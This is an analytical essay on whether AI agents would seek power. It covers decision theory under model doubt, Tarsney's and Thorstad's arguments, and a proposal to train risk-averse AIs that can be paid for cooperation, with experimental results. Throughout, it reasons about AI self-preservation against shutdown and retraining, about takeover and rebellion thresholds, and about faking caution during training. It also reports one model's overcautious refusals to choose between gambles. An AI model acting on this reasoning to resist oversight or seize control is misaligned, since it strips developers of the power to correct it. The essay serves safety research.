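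This kind of result can still apply to an agent that doubts its model. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the theorem to many ways of making decisions, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. Hansen and Sargent's rule qualifies if the agent cares only about the final outcome and λ is fixed, because the agent then makes the same choices as a more risk-averse agent that trusts the model.

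A max-min agent does not maximize expected utility, because it has no single probability distribution. Omohundro argues that anyone who departs from expected utility is open to exploitation and that a self-improving AI would remove this weakness, so he would expect a max-min agent to change. Bostrom is more cautious, because an agent that doesn't expect to meet clever bookmakers loses little by having incoherent beliefs.

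### How much the claim predicts

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) looks for a version of the claim that needs fewer assumptions. His agent faces a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. Each strategy produces a probability distribution over these outcomes, and the agent has more power in a position that makes a wider range of distributions available.

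Tarsney represents ignorance of the agent's goal by drawing its utility function at random. The draw favours no outcome, rules out no pattern of preferences, and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent to everything. If one position offers every outcome another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose the wider one. If the wider position extends the range of outcomes in every direction, the agent almost certainly chooses it and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there. Money or computing power might extend an agent's range in this way, though Tarsney admits that this takes quite a bit of idealisation.

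Real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others, and then it may be impossible to rank the options by power. Tarsney proves this with an example, described here for four outcomes. In the first position, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with three of the outcomes and hates the fourth prefers the first position, which guarantees success instead of giving it a 5/6 chance. An agent that wants just one of the four prefers the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance of success instead of 1/3. Ranking the two positions by power therefore can't predict which one an agent will choose without some information about its goal.

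Doubt can change which kind of power an agent wants. Suppose the four outcomes are worth 0, 20, 50 and 100. An agent that trusts the odds values eliminating the worst outcome at 57 and raising the chance of the best at 62, so it chooses to raise the chance of the best. For a doubtful agent with λ = 50, the values are 47 and 45, so it eliminates the worst instead. Its imagined opponent can make an unlikely disaster more likely, but can't give any probability to one that the reference model rules out, because the relative entropy would be infinite. A doubtful agent therefore has an extra reason to want the power to prevent disasters. If it regards being switched off as the disaster, it may want the power to stop people from switching it off.

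The argument is most predictive for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser could do better than absolute power, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney expects the argument to be much less predictive for agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals have rivals and seeking power is risky.

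### From usefulness to pursuit

Money would help most people achieve their goals, yet most wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) uses this example to separate three increasingly strong claims that others often treat as one. The first is that power would help with many goals. The second is that many intelligent agents would pursue power. The third is that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that inferring a catastrophe requires the third claim.

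He objects to Turner and colleagues' counting argument in particular. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent can count sheep forever but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most rearrangements of the rewards favour going there. Either designers have an easy way to make agents safe, or a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, in which case the number of options predicts little about its behaviour.

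Thorstad also doubts that rearranged goals are relevant. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Nor does it follow that an AI that learns its values from reasonable training could easily have ended up with terrible ones.

The best reply starts from Tarsney's result that an agent that could widen its options in every direction would accept some risk to do so. This takes the argument from the claim that power is useful to the claim that an agent would pursue it. Dreamland doesn't undermine the result, which rests on comparing what an agent can do in two positions instead of counting states. An agent that stays on can usually still choose to do nothing, which is about all a switched-off agent can do.

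The result rarely applies, though, as the bank robbery shows. The robber gains money but gives up the chance of living honestly, so their options have not widened in every direction. Tarsney responds to this kind of scruple by arguing that if we know nothing about an agent's values, the agent is no more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it. He adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about.

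Thorstad would answer that we do know something, because people choose how to train these systems. He reports that GPT-4o, when asked to imagine being a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, refused to give everyone tumours for research. A language model's answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of what an agent would do with real power. But Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of actual AI systems will be anything like random, so his theorem alone can't show that those systems will seek power.

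Scruples also don't have to be very strong to prevent the worst outcome. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs with nation-states, which seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they care somewhat about the welfare of people elsewhere. The disagreement is therefore about how much AI systems will care about those who stand in their way, and how much they could gain by not caring.

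### Many goals, or one goal in many situations

Cash is useful for many goals, but a robust investor in these models has only one, which is to spend over a lifetime. The investor wants the safe asset because it keeps its value in situations they can't foresee. The power-seeking argument, by contrast, is meant to hold even if the agent knows exactly what will happen. The uncertainty in that argument is the observer's, about the agent's goal.

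The two ideas can lead to different choices of assets. Horváth's pension fund responded to doubt by matching its assets to the pensions it had promised, which usually means holding long-term bonds. These bonds suit the fund's goal but would be a poor general-purpose reserve. Ambiguity-averse employees bought more of their employer's shares, which would be an even worse reserve.

Maenhout's investor gains no power in Tarsney's sense by selling shares for cash. The investor can swap either asset for the other at any time without cost, so 100 in cash and 100 in shares allow the same future plans. An extra 4 of wealth does increase the investor's power, since someone with 104 can do everything that someone with 100 can, if necessary by throwing 4 away. By this definition, saving is power-seeking even if it takes nothing from anyone, which supports Thorstad's point that power in the technical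 sense is very different from domination.

For an agent that doubts its model, there may not be a single answer to whether reserves help it achieve its goal. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it means to promote a goal. If promoting a goal means making success more likely, the agent has at least two sets of probabilities to choose from. Selling shares to hold reserves can make an investor less likely to reach a savings target under the reference model but more likely under the worst case.

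### Where accumulation stops

Households that can't borrow and are impatient enough relative to the return on saving build up only a bounded buffer, however strongly they doubt their model. Bostrom argues that impatience would not stop a superintelligence from expanding. An agent that discounts the future cares little about resources it would gain in 100 million years, but it also cares little about the resources it would use to send a probe shortly before then.

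The two results are consistent. Discounting applies to both the cost and the benefit of a distant investment, so investing is worthwhile only if the benefit is large enough to justify the short wait between them. The household stops saving because its return is too low to justify that wait. Bostrom assumes that a mature technology would let an agent expand using extremely few resources, which amounts to a very high return.

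Giving an agent a limited goal doesn't guarantee that it will seek only limited resources either. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32, and then to check again. If checking had no downside and the agent had nothing better to do, it would never stop checking.

A small cost changes this. Suppose that success is worth 100 and failure 0, and the agent starts with a 1% chance that it has made a mistake. Each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining chance and costs 0.05. (These numbers are not Bostrom's.) The first check is worth 0.9 to a trusting agent, the second 0.09 and the third only 0.009, so it makes two. Doubt raises the number:

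| Entropy penalty λ | Checks before the agent stops |
|---|---|
| Infinite (full trust) | 2 |
| 20 | 3 |
| 5 | 9 |
| 1 | 43 |
| 0.02 | 0 |

At λ = 20, the strongest doubt in the earlier table of gambles, the agent makes just one extra check. Much stronger doubt leads to much more checking, but that doubt depends on worst cases that no reasonable agent would find believable. In the last row, a check is no longer worthwhile, because the agent is so afraid of the remaining chance of error that reducing it tenfold hardly helps.

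So doubt can move the stopping point a long way, but an agent that must give something up to gather more resources will still stop at some point. Bostrom himself gives cases where expansion would not be worthwhile, such as when an agent lacks the technology to gather resources efficiently or arrives after its competitors have taken them.

### Doubt about the attempt and doubt about the alternative

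When Maenhout's investor has more doubt about its model, it holds a larger fraction of its wealth in the safe asset, but that wealth grows more slowly on average. For an agent that could also seize control of resources, the effect of more doubt depends on what the agent doubts.

Suppose an agent has a secure position worth 50 and could try to seize control, which is worth 100 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. An agent that trusts its model tries if the chance of success is above 50%. Doubt about whether the attempt will work raises this threshold to 62% with λ = 100 and 92% with λ = 20, so the agent is less likely to try.

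Now suppose that the agent is certain to gain control if it tries, but leaving other people in charge leads to a value of 100 or 0 with equal probability. The trusting agent takes control only if control is worth more than 50. The agent with λ = 100 takes it if it is worth more than 38, and the agent with λ = 20 if it is worth more than 14. In this case, doubt about what others will do makes control more attractive.

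In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds a related tendency in agents that don't doubt their model. Even if an agent's desires are random, rational choice is biased towards options that leave less to chance. This bias favours gaining control if the agent can do so reliably, but counts against risky attempts. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering people might close off options, because it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

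An attempt to take over from humans would be unprecedented, so a robust agent would have good reason to distrust its own forecast of success. But it might have just as little experience of what people will do once they decide to retrain or replace it. We therefore can't tell whether an agent that doubts its model is more or less likely to seek control unless we know which part of the model it trusts least.

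### Acquisition is excluded by assumption

Maenhout's investor can only spend, save and trade with willing partners at given prices, and the households in Ma and colleagues' model can only spend and save. None of them can remove anyone else's options, so it is an assumption of these models, not a finding, that agents don't respond to doubt by taking other people's resources.

The hoarding banks in Caballero and Krishnamurthy's model leave other banks with less help, but they only keep their own cash and cannot seize anyone else's.

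Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't fill this gap, because its setting has a single agent and nobody to take resources from. Tarsney points out that power in his sense isn't inherently a contest. If friends ordering a pizza would each accept any suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. Power becomes at least partly a contest when people want different things and won't give way.

To see what the assumption hides, we can add taking to the two-period household model. With wealth of 5.62, the household saved 0.94 if it trusted its income forecast and 1 if its doubt, 1/λ, was 1. Now suppose that it can also take money from a neighbour for use in the second period, and that for each unit it takes, it must give up k units of current spending, perhaps to pay legal fees. The household is sure it will succeed and doesn't care about the neighbour.

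If k is above 1, saving is the cheaper way to build reserves, and the household takes nothing, however strong its doubts. If k is below 1, taking is cheaper, and even a household with no doubts takes instead of saving. At k = 0.5, the trusting household takes 2.79 and the doubtful one takes 2.82. Halving the cost of reserves nearly triples the amount the household wants, while doubt adds about 1%.

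In this example, doubt affects how much the household wants, and the price determines where the household gets it. Laws, guards and competitors all raise k. So do scruples, because a household that dislikes harming its neighbour loses more than legal fees when it takes from them. Thorstad and the people he criticises in effect disagree about how large k is for a very capable AI. Models of investors provide no estimate of k because they leave out taking altogether, as if k were infinite.

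The example is deliberately simple. If the household might fail at taking and be punished, doubt about its chances would discourage it from trying. If the household would hold no reserves when it trusted its model, doubt could make it want some, and with k below 1 it would get them by taking.

### What each side can claim

The case for seeing reserves as a hedge rather than a means to power rests on their cost. An investor who doubts their model buys reserves at the market price from a willing seller and gives up expected returns for the protection. A household with similar doubts spends less today. Both could have kept the money invested or spent it, so their reserves show that they were willing to pay for safety, not that they wanted control over anyone. If good evidence removes their doubt, they have reason to reduce their reserves, whereas an agent accumulating for power would have no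 such reason because more options would still be useful to it.

Those who see this as the first step of stockpiling can grant all this and point out that the agent can spend the money on anything. Precautionary savings can later pay for computing power, lawyers or a rival's assets. In a crisis, cash also gives its owner options that people with assets they can't sell lack. If the doubt concerns errors that no data could reveal, the agent may never judge it safe to give up the reserves. An agent that has learned to want more protection may also start taking what it used to buy as soon as it can, because taking is cheaper.

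This second argument is strongest for a capable agent in a place where few people could stop it, and weak for an ordinary investor in a functioning market. It also assumes that the agent is willing to use its reserves against others, which doesn't follow from doubt about its model. A growing bank balance is equally consistent with caution and with power-seeking. The agent's behavior when it can easily take something, or after its doubts have gone, would be more informative.

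### An agent that does not consume

Investors and households save to spend later, but an AI agent may not consume anything for its own enjoyment. How much of the saving result applies to an AI agent depends on what it uses resources for.

Suppose an agent cares only about its wealth on some final date, as a fund manager might. It already saves everything, so doubt affects only how it divides its wealth between assets. In the running example, a trusting agent earns an average of 4.8% a year and one with θ = 5 earns 3.4%. At those rates, a starting wealth of 100 grows after 30 years to about 424 for the trusting agent and 278 for the doubting one. The trusting agent then holds more even of the safe asset, 225 against 213.

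A paperclip maker is different because turning steel and energy into paperclips is its form of spending. Suppose every paperclip is worth the same to it, however many it already has, but it discounts later ones by 4% a year. It doesn't care about keeping production steady, so it invests everything until a fixed end date if the return it can count on is above 4%, and turns everything into paperclips at once if the return is lower. With the same market and Maenhout's scaling, that return is 5.5% when θ = 2 and 3.4% when θ = 5, so the more doubtful agent uses up its resources immediately. If its discount rate were below the riskless rate of 2%, it would wait until the end however much it doubted its model.

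The argument for precautionary saving applies best to an agent with running costs. An AI that must pay for electricity and computing time, and can do nothing once it runs out of money, loses far more from a bad month than it gains from an equally good one. If it distrusts its income forecasts, it has much the same reason as a household to build a buffer. Impatience limits how large a buffer a household builds, but this limit is less certain to apply to an AI, because designers may build agents that give next year's results the same weight as today's.

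The buffer and the choice of safe assets also depend on diminishing returns, meaning that the first units of a resource matter more to the agent than later ones. Designers may be able to influence this, and one proposal is to train AI systems to be risk-averse about resources.

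## A proposal to train AI systems to be risk-averse about resources

Resources help with almost any goal, so developers may find it hard to stop an AI system from wanting them. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, propose instead to train AI systems to value each extra dollar, or hour of computing time, less than the one before. If such a system turned out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developers hadn't intended, it might prefer a modest payment to a risky attempt to seize control.

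### What it costs to buy cooperation

Suppose a misaligned AI wants only paperclips, can turn every dollar into the same number of them, and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe if it tries. If every paperclip is worth the same to it, its developers would have to promise it more than half the universe to make it cooperate. They wouldn't want to give up that much, and the AI would have little reason to believe such a promise.

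Thornley and MacAskill recommend aiming for the utility function

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay, and α measures its dislike of risk. In their main example α is 0.01. Utility can never rise above 1, and $394 is already enough for 0.98, so the rest of the universe would add almost nothing. The AI's attitude to a given gamble is the same at every level of wealth, so it wouldn't become bolder as it grew richer.

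Let q be the probability that a rebellion succeeds, and p the probability that the developers keep a promise to pay x for cooperation. A failed rebellion and a broken promise both leave the AI with nothing. It cooperates if p(1 − exp(−αx)) is greater than q, so when the prize for rebelling is enormous the offer must exceed

x = (1/α) log(p/(p − q))

With α = 0.01 and a 50% chance of successful rebellion, the formula gives:

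| Chance that the developers pay | Smallest whole-dollar offer that works |
|---|---|
| 99% | $71 |
| 90% | $82 |
| 60% | $180 |
| 51% | $394 |
| 50.1% | $622 |
| 50% or less | None |

In Thornley and MacAskill's 51% case, $394 amounts to a wage of about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future pay at 10% a year. They suggest paying tens or even thousands of times more, partly in case developers misjudge the AI's attitude to risk and partly because the AI may deserve moral consideration.

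Training wouldn't have to hit the target α exactly. An AI with an α of one millionth is almost risk-neutral about sums of $1,000, yet an offer of $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, would still buy its cooperation. But an AI that is too risk-averse might prefer a small, more certain gain from stealing. Given a choice between a 51% chance of $394 for cooperating and a 99% chance of successfully stealing $10, an AI with α = 0.01 would cooperate, but one with an α above about 0.07 would steal.

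### Doubt and the credibility of the payer

Thornley and MacAskill want an AI that chooses $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing. A risk-neutral agent takes the gamble if it trusts the odds. If it doubts them with λ = 100, it takes the $40, because the gamble is worth about $38 to it. Their utility function gives the gamble the same value when α = 1/100.

A promise of $40 is not the same as a certain $40, however. The calculation that follows is worked out here and does not come from Thornley and MacAskill. If the agent's reference model gives the promise a probability p of being kept, an agent with λ = 100 values it at

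−100 log(1 − p(1 − exp(−0.4)))

This is less than the value of the gamble when p is below about 96%, so the agent returns to the gamble. Stronger doubt lowers the threshold to 79% at λ = 50 and 57% at λ = 20. The threshold can't fall below 50%, because an extremely doubtful agent cares only about which option is less likely to leave it with nothing.

These figures assume that the agent doubts the promise and the gamble equally. It might instead trust the coin but distrust the people promising it money. Suppose they promise $60, and the agent's best estimate is that they will pay with 95% probability. If it trusts that estimate, it values the promise at $57 and accepts. If it trusts the coin but doubts the payer with λ = 20, it values the promise at only $47 and prefers the gamble. A more cautious agent leans further towards the option it trusts most, so making an AI more cautious could make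 it more likely to gamble if it regards its developers as the least predictable part of the problem.

Thornley and MacAskill say developers should earn that trust by actually paying AI systems, both in training and afterwards. Companies could also adopt honesty policies, charitable trusts could honour reasonable requests from AI systems, and the law could let AI systems own property and sign contracts. Small payments make trust easier to earn, because an AI will know that its developers can afford them, and it can check a long record of earlier payments. But developers control almost everything an AI sees, and some developers will make fake offers, so an AI may struggle to tell a real record from an invented one.

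### When control looks safer

Thornley and MacAskill also consider an AI that might seize control to prevent a disaster. They add a 20% risk of a catastrophe that would be as bad for the AI as losing $2,000. A successful takeover would prevent the catastrophe, while a payment of $394 would only offset part of the loss.

If the AI rebels, it fails half the time, which leaves a 10% chance of catastrophe. If it cooperates, the chance is 20%, but in 51% of those cases it has its payment, so the chance of a catastrophe with no payment is 9.8%. Utility falls so steeply with losses that a catastrophe with the payment counts only about a fiftieth as much as one without it. The AI therefore still cooperates, but by a narrow margin.

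This result holds only if the catastrophe doesn't affect whether the AI gets its money. If the catastrophe it fears is being shut down or retrained, the payment might be useless when that happens. Cooperating would then leave the AI with the full 20% risk, and it would rebel. Thornley and MacAskill identify the chance of receiving and spending the payment during a catastrophe as the key factor in a related problem.

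### How developers might train for it

Developers could write risk aversion into the document that describes how they want a model to behave, and train the model on that document. They could also train it on synthetic texts about risk-averse AI systems, reinforce cautious answers to hypothetical questions, or adjust the model's internal activity while it runs.

Two further suggestions involve real payments. In one, resource lottery training, the AI chooses between, say, $4 for sure and an even chance of $10 or nothing, and keeps the money it receives. Developers reinforce the choices that the target utility function favours.

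Payment-augmented reinforcement learning adds payments to ordinary training, in which the AI earns a numerical reward for doing well. Developers set the payments so that each extra unit of reward raises the target utility by the same amount. If that amount is 0.1, the first unit pays about $11 and the ninth about $69, because each extra dollar adds less utility as the AI gets richer. An AI that maximises its average reward will prefer a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 9 or nothing. In total payments, it is choosing a certain $69 over an even chance of $230 or nothing, so the same training teaches it to be cautious about dollars.

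Thornley and MacAskill are cautiously optimistic, mainly because risk aversion is easy to reward accurately. A short calculation shows which gamble the target utility function favours, whereas it can be hard to tell whether millions of lines of code follow an instruction. Training also doesn't have to be exact, since an AI with the wrong goal can still accept a deal if it is cautious enough about resources. AIs may also learn risk aversion quickly. Thornley and MacAskill cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which 32 training examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles. An AI that learned caution before it understood its situation and formed long-term goals would have no reason to fake it.

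An AI that already wanted vast resources might fake caution until training was over. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge this danger but think that risk-aversion training would make it less likely. Developers also can't safely train an AI on a real opportunity to take over the world, so they have to hope that caution learned on small gambles carries over to a gigantic one.

### What experiments have found

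Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested that hope on Qwen3-8B, a small language model. They trained it on low-stakes gambles and then gave it choices with astronomically large prizes. Before training, it picked the safe option about 2% of the time. The rate rose to around 70% after training on worked examples, 52% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 39% when they steered the model's internal activity.

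The caution carried over at least partially across 98 orders of magnitude, but Zhang and colleagues don't consider it consistent enough for a reliable failsafe. A model that chooses the safe option 70% of the time would have only a 3% chance of choosing it ten times in a row if the choices were independent.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four models to behave as if the description were always in their prompt. They tested them on reformatted versions of Zhang and colleagues' test, for example with the decision embedded in a larger task. The best versions of the two Qwen models made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on the original test. On the two Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better.

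Statements of identity such as "I am risk-averse" worked better than rules for particular situations. Precision was harder to achieve, and the larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question in a set of gambles close to the point of indifference.

The training also made all four models favor immediate rewards more, while their interest in wealth stayed about the same. Impatience could limit an AI's savings, but it would also raise the wage needed to buy its cooperation. An AI that discounts future pay at 50% a year instead of 10% needs about 54 cents a day for the same present value. Thornley co-authored both studies, so independent tests would be valuable.

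Many recent models are moving away from risk aversion. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.6 tokens, or 38% of the prize, the same fraction at which Thornley and MacAskill's example AI values its $100 gamble. GPT-5.1 valued it at 9.3 and GPT-5.6 at 9.5, which the study counts as perfect risk neutrality. (The figure is probably below 10 because the sure amounts went up in whole tokens.)

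Claude Opus 5 was an exception because it was more cautious and more sensitive to context, and Opus 5.5 was so cautious that it often refused to choose. Opus 5's valuation changed by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the choices together or separately, while the valuations of three other leading models didn't change. The study's text calls Opus 5 more stable than the others, but its figures show the opposite. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that choices between lotteries may not predict what a model does in more realistic situations.

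Ordinary safety training may already make models somewhat more cautious. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) found across 50 language models that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty increases risk aversion, and that a 10% higher ethics score reduces appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. Newer models could still be closer to risk neutrality because they are more likely to calculate expected values.

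A further experiment, in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), separates a model's estimate of how risky a situation is from how cautiously it then acts. Five of six models ranked in almost the same order of caution across three tasks, so for most of them, risk attitude seems to be a trait of the model rather than an effect of the task.

Gambles with stated odds can't show whether a model distrusts those odds. Dhoot and colleagues come closer to testing this with a version that replaces the numbers with words such as "likely". Ellsberg's two-urn experiment would better test whether a model trained to be risk-averse is also averse to unknown odds, including the odds that a stranger will pay.

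### Near-certain success and lost warnings

Payment stops deterring an AI from rebelling once the AI is more confident that it can take over than that its developers will pay. An AI that was sure of receiving $800 would rebel only if its chance of success was above 99.97%, but an extremely powerful AI might have that high a chance. Thornley and MacAskill reply that less powerful systems will probably come first, and that developers could pay them to find security flaws, monitor other AI systems and help align their successors. Payment would then have to deter them only until that work was finished.

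Risk aversion could also deprive people of a warning that an AI is misaligned. A risk-neutral AI with a 5% chance of success might attempt a takeover and fail, alerting everyone to the danger, while a risk-averse one with the same goal might behave well until its chances improved. To learn an AI's goals without such an attempt, Thornley and MacAskill would give it money to spend largely as it likes and watch what it buys. Researchers could then study a misaligned system before it did any harm.

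A failed takeover attempt would probably persuade more people than a paid confession, but relying on one means accepting the 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. A very cautious AI, however, might refuse to confess in exchange for payment, for fear that people would shut it down afterwards.

### Bribes and threats

If developers can steer an AI with small payments, criminals or other AI systems might do the same. Thornley and MacAskill reply that the AI will usually trust its developers more, because a stranger's offer could be a test or a lie. The stranger can't make up for this lower trust by offering more. The AI would choose a 51% chance of $394 from its developers over a 50% chance of the whole universe from anyone else.

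This reply works less well for threats, because the AI's utility has an upper limit but no lower one. In one example, an AI likes blue paperclips and hates red ones, and it would give up an almost certain, unlimited supply of blue ones to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. Someone who threatened to make red paperclips could therefore have great power over the AI, even if it thought the threat was almost certainly empty.

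A threat against the AI's money would be weaker, since the AI can't lose more than it has. But Thornley and MacAskill expect the training to shape what the AI ultimately values as well as its attitude to money, so it may also be cautious about things other than money.

### Work that requires risk

Thornley and MacAskill want the AI to be cautious only about its own resources. Research and business often require risk-taking, and an AI that always refused to take risks would be of little use. They compare the AI they propose to a hedge fund trader who is careful with personal savings but takes risks with the fund's money because the trader's bonus rewards it.

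Suppose developers want a misaligned AI to solve a safety problem, and the solution would lower its chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral AI would demand almost 2% of the universe, while the risk-averse AI in the proposal's example would accept $1.99. If nobody can judge the work yet, developers could promise to pay later. If the work would eliminate the risk-averse AI's chance of a successful rebellion, and the AI had a 51% chance of being paid after five years, developers would have to promise it about $633.

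They concede that fear of catastrophe could still make an AI disobey. If an instruction raised a tiny risk of catastrophe a thousandfold, the AI would follow it only if it was more than 99.9% sure that it could still receive and spend its pay in a catastrophe. They therefore advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with a goal such as maximising welfare without limits. They think it fits better with following instructions within set rules.

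### What the AI does with its pay

A misaligned AI could save its wages and use them against people. Thornley and MacAskill answer that 10 cents a day would add little to the power of systems that may already be running companies and advising world leaders. They also expect the AI's caution to keep it out of risky investments, so its wealth would grow slowly.

The running example supports this second point. In that market, an AI with α = 0.01 that cares about its wealth in a year's time would hold about $234 in shares. This amount, (μ − r)/(ασ²), doesn't depend on wealth, so an AI with $1 million would keep more than $999,000 in the safe asset.

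Those safe savings could still build up. Ma and colleagues' proof of a ceiling on wealth doesn't cover this AI, because its dislike of a fixed money gamble doesn't fade as it gets richer. Diminishing utility also doesn't mean that it would lose interest in money. Thornley and MacAskill point out that utility differences describe choices between gambles, not how hard an agent will work for another dollar. They suggest training AI systems to work equally hard at any level of wealth. Such an AI would still take a fortune if it could do so safely, even though it would refuse to risk its wages for one.
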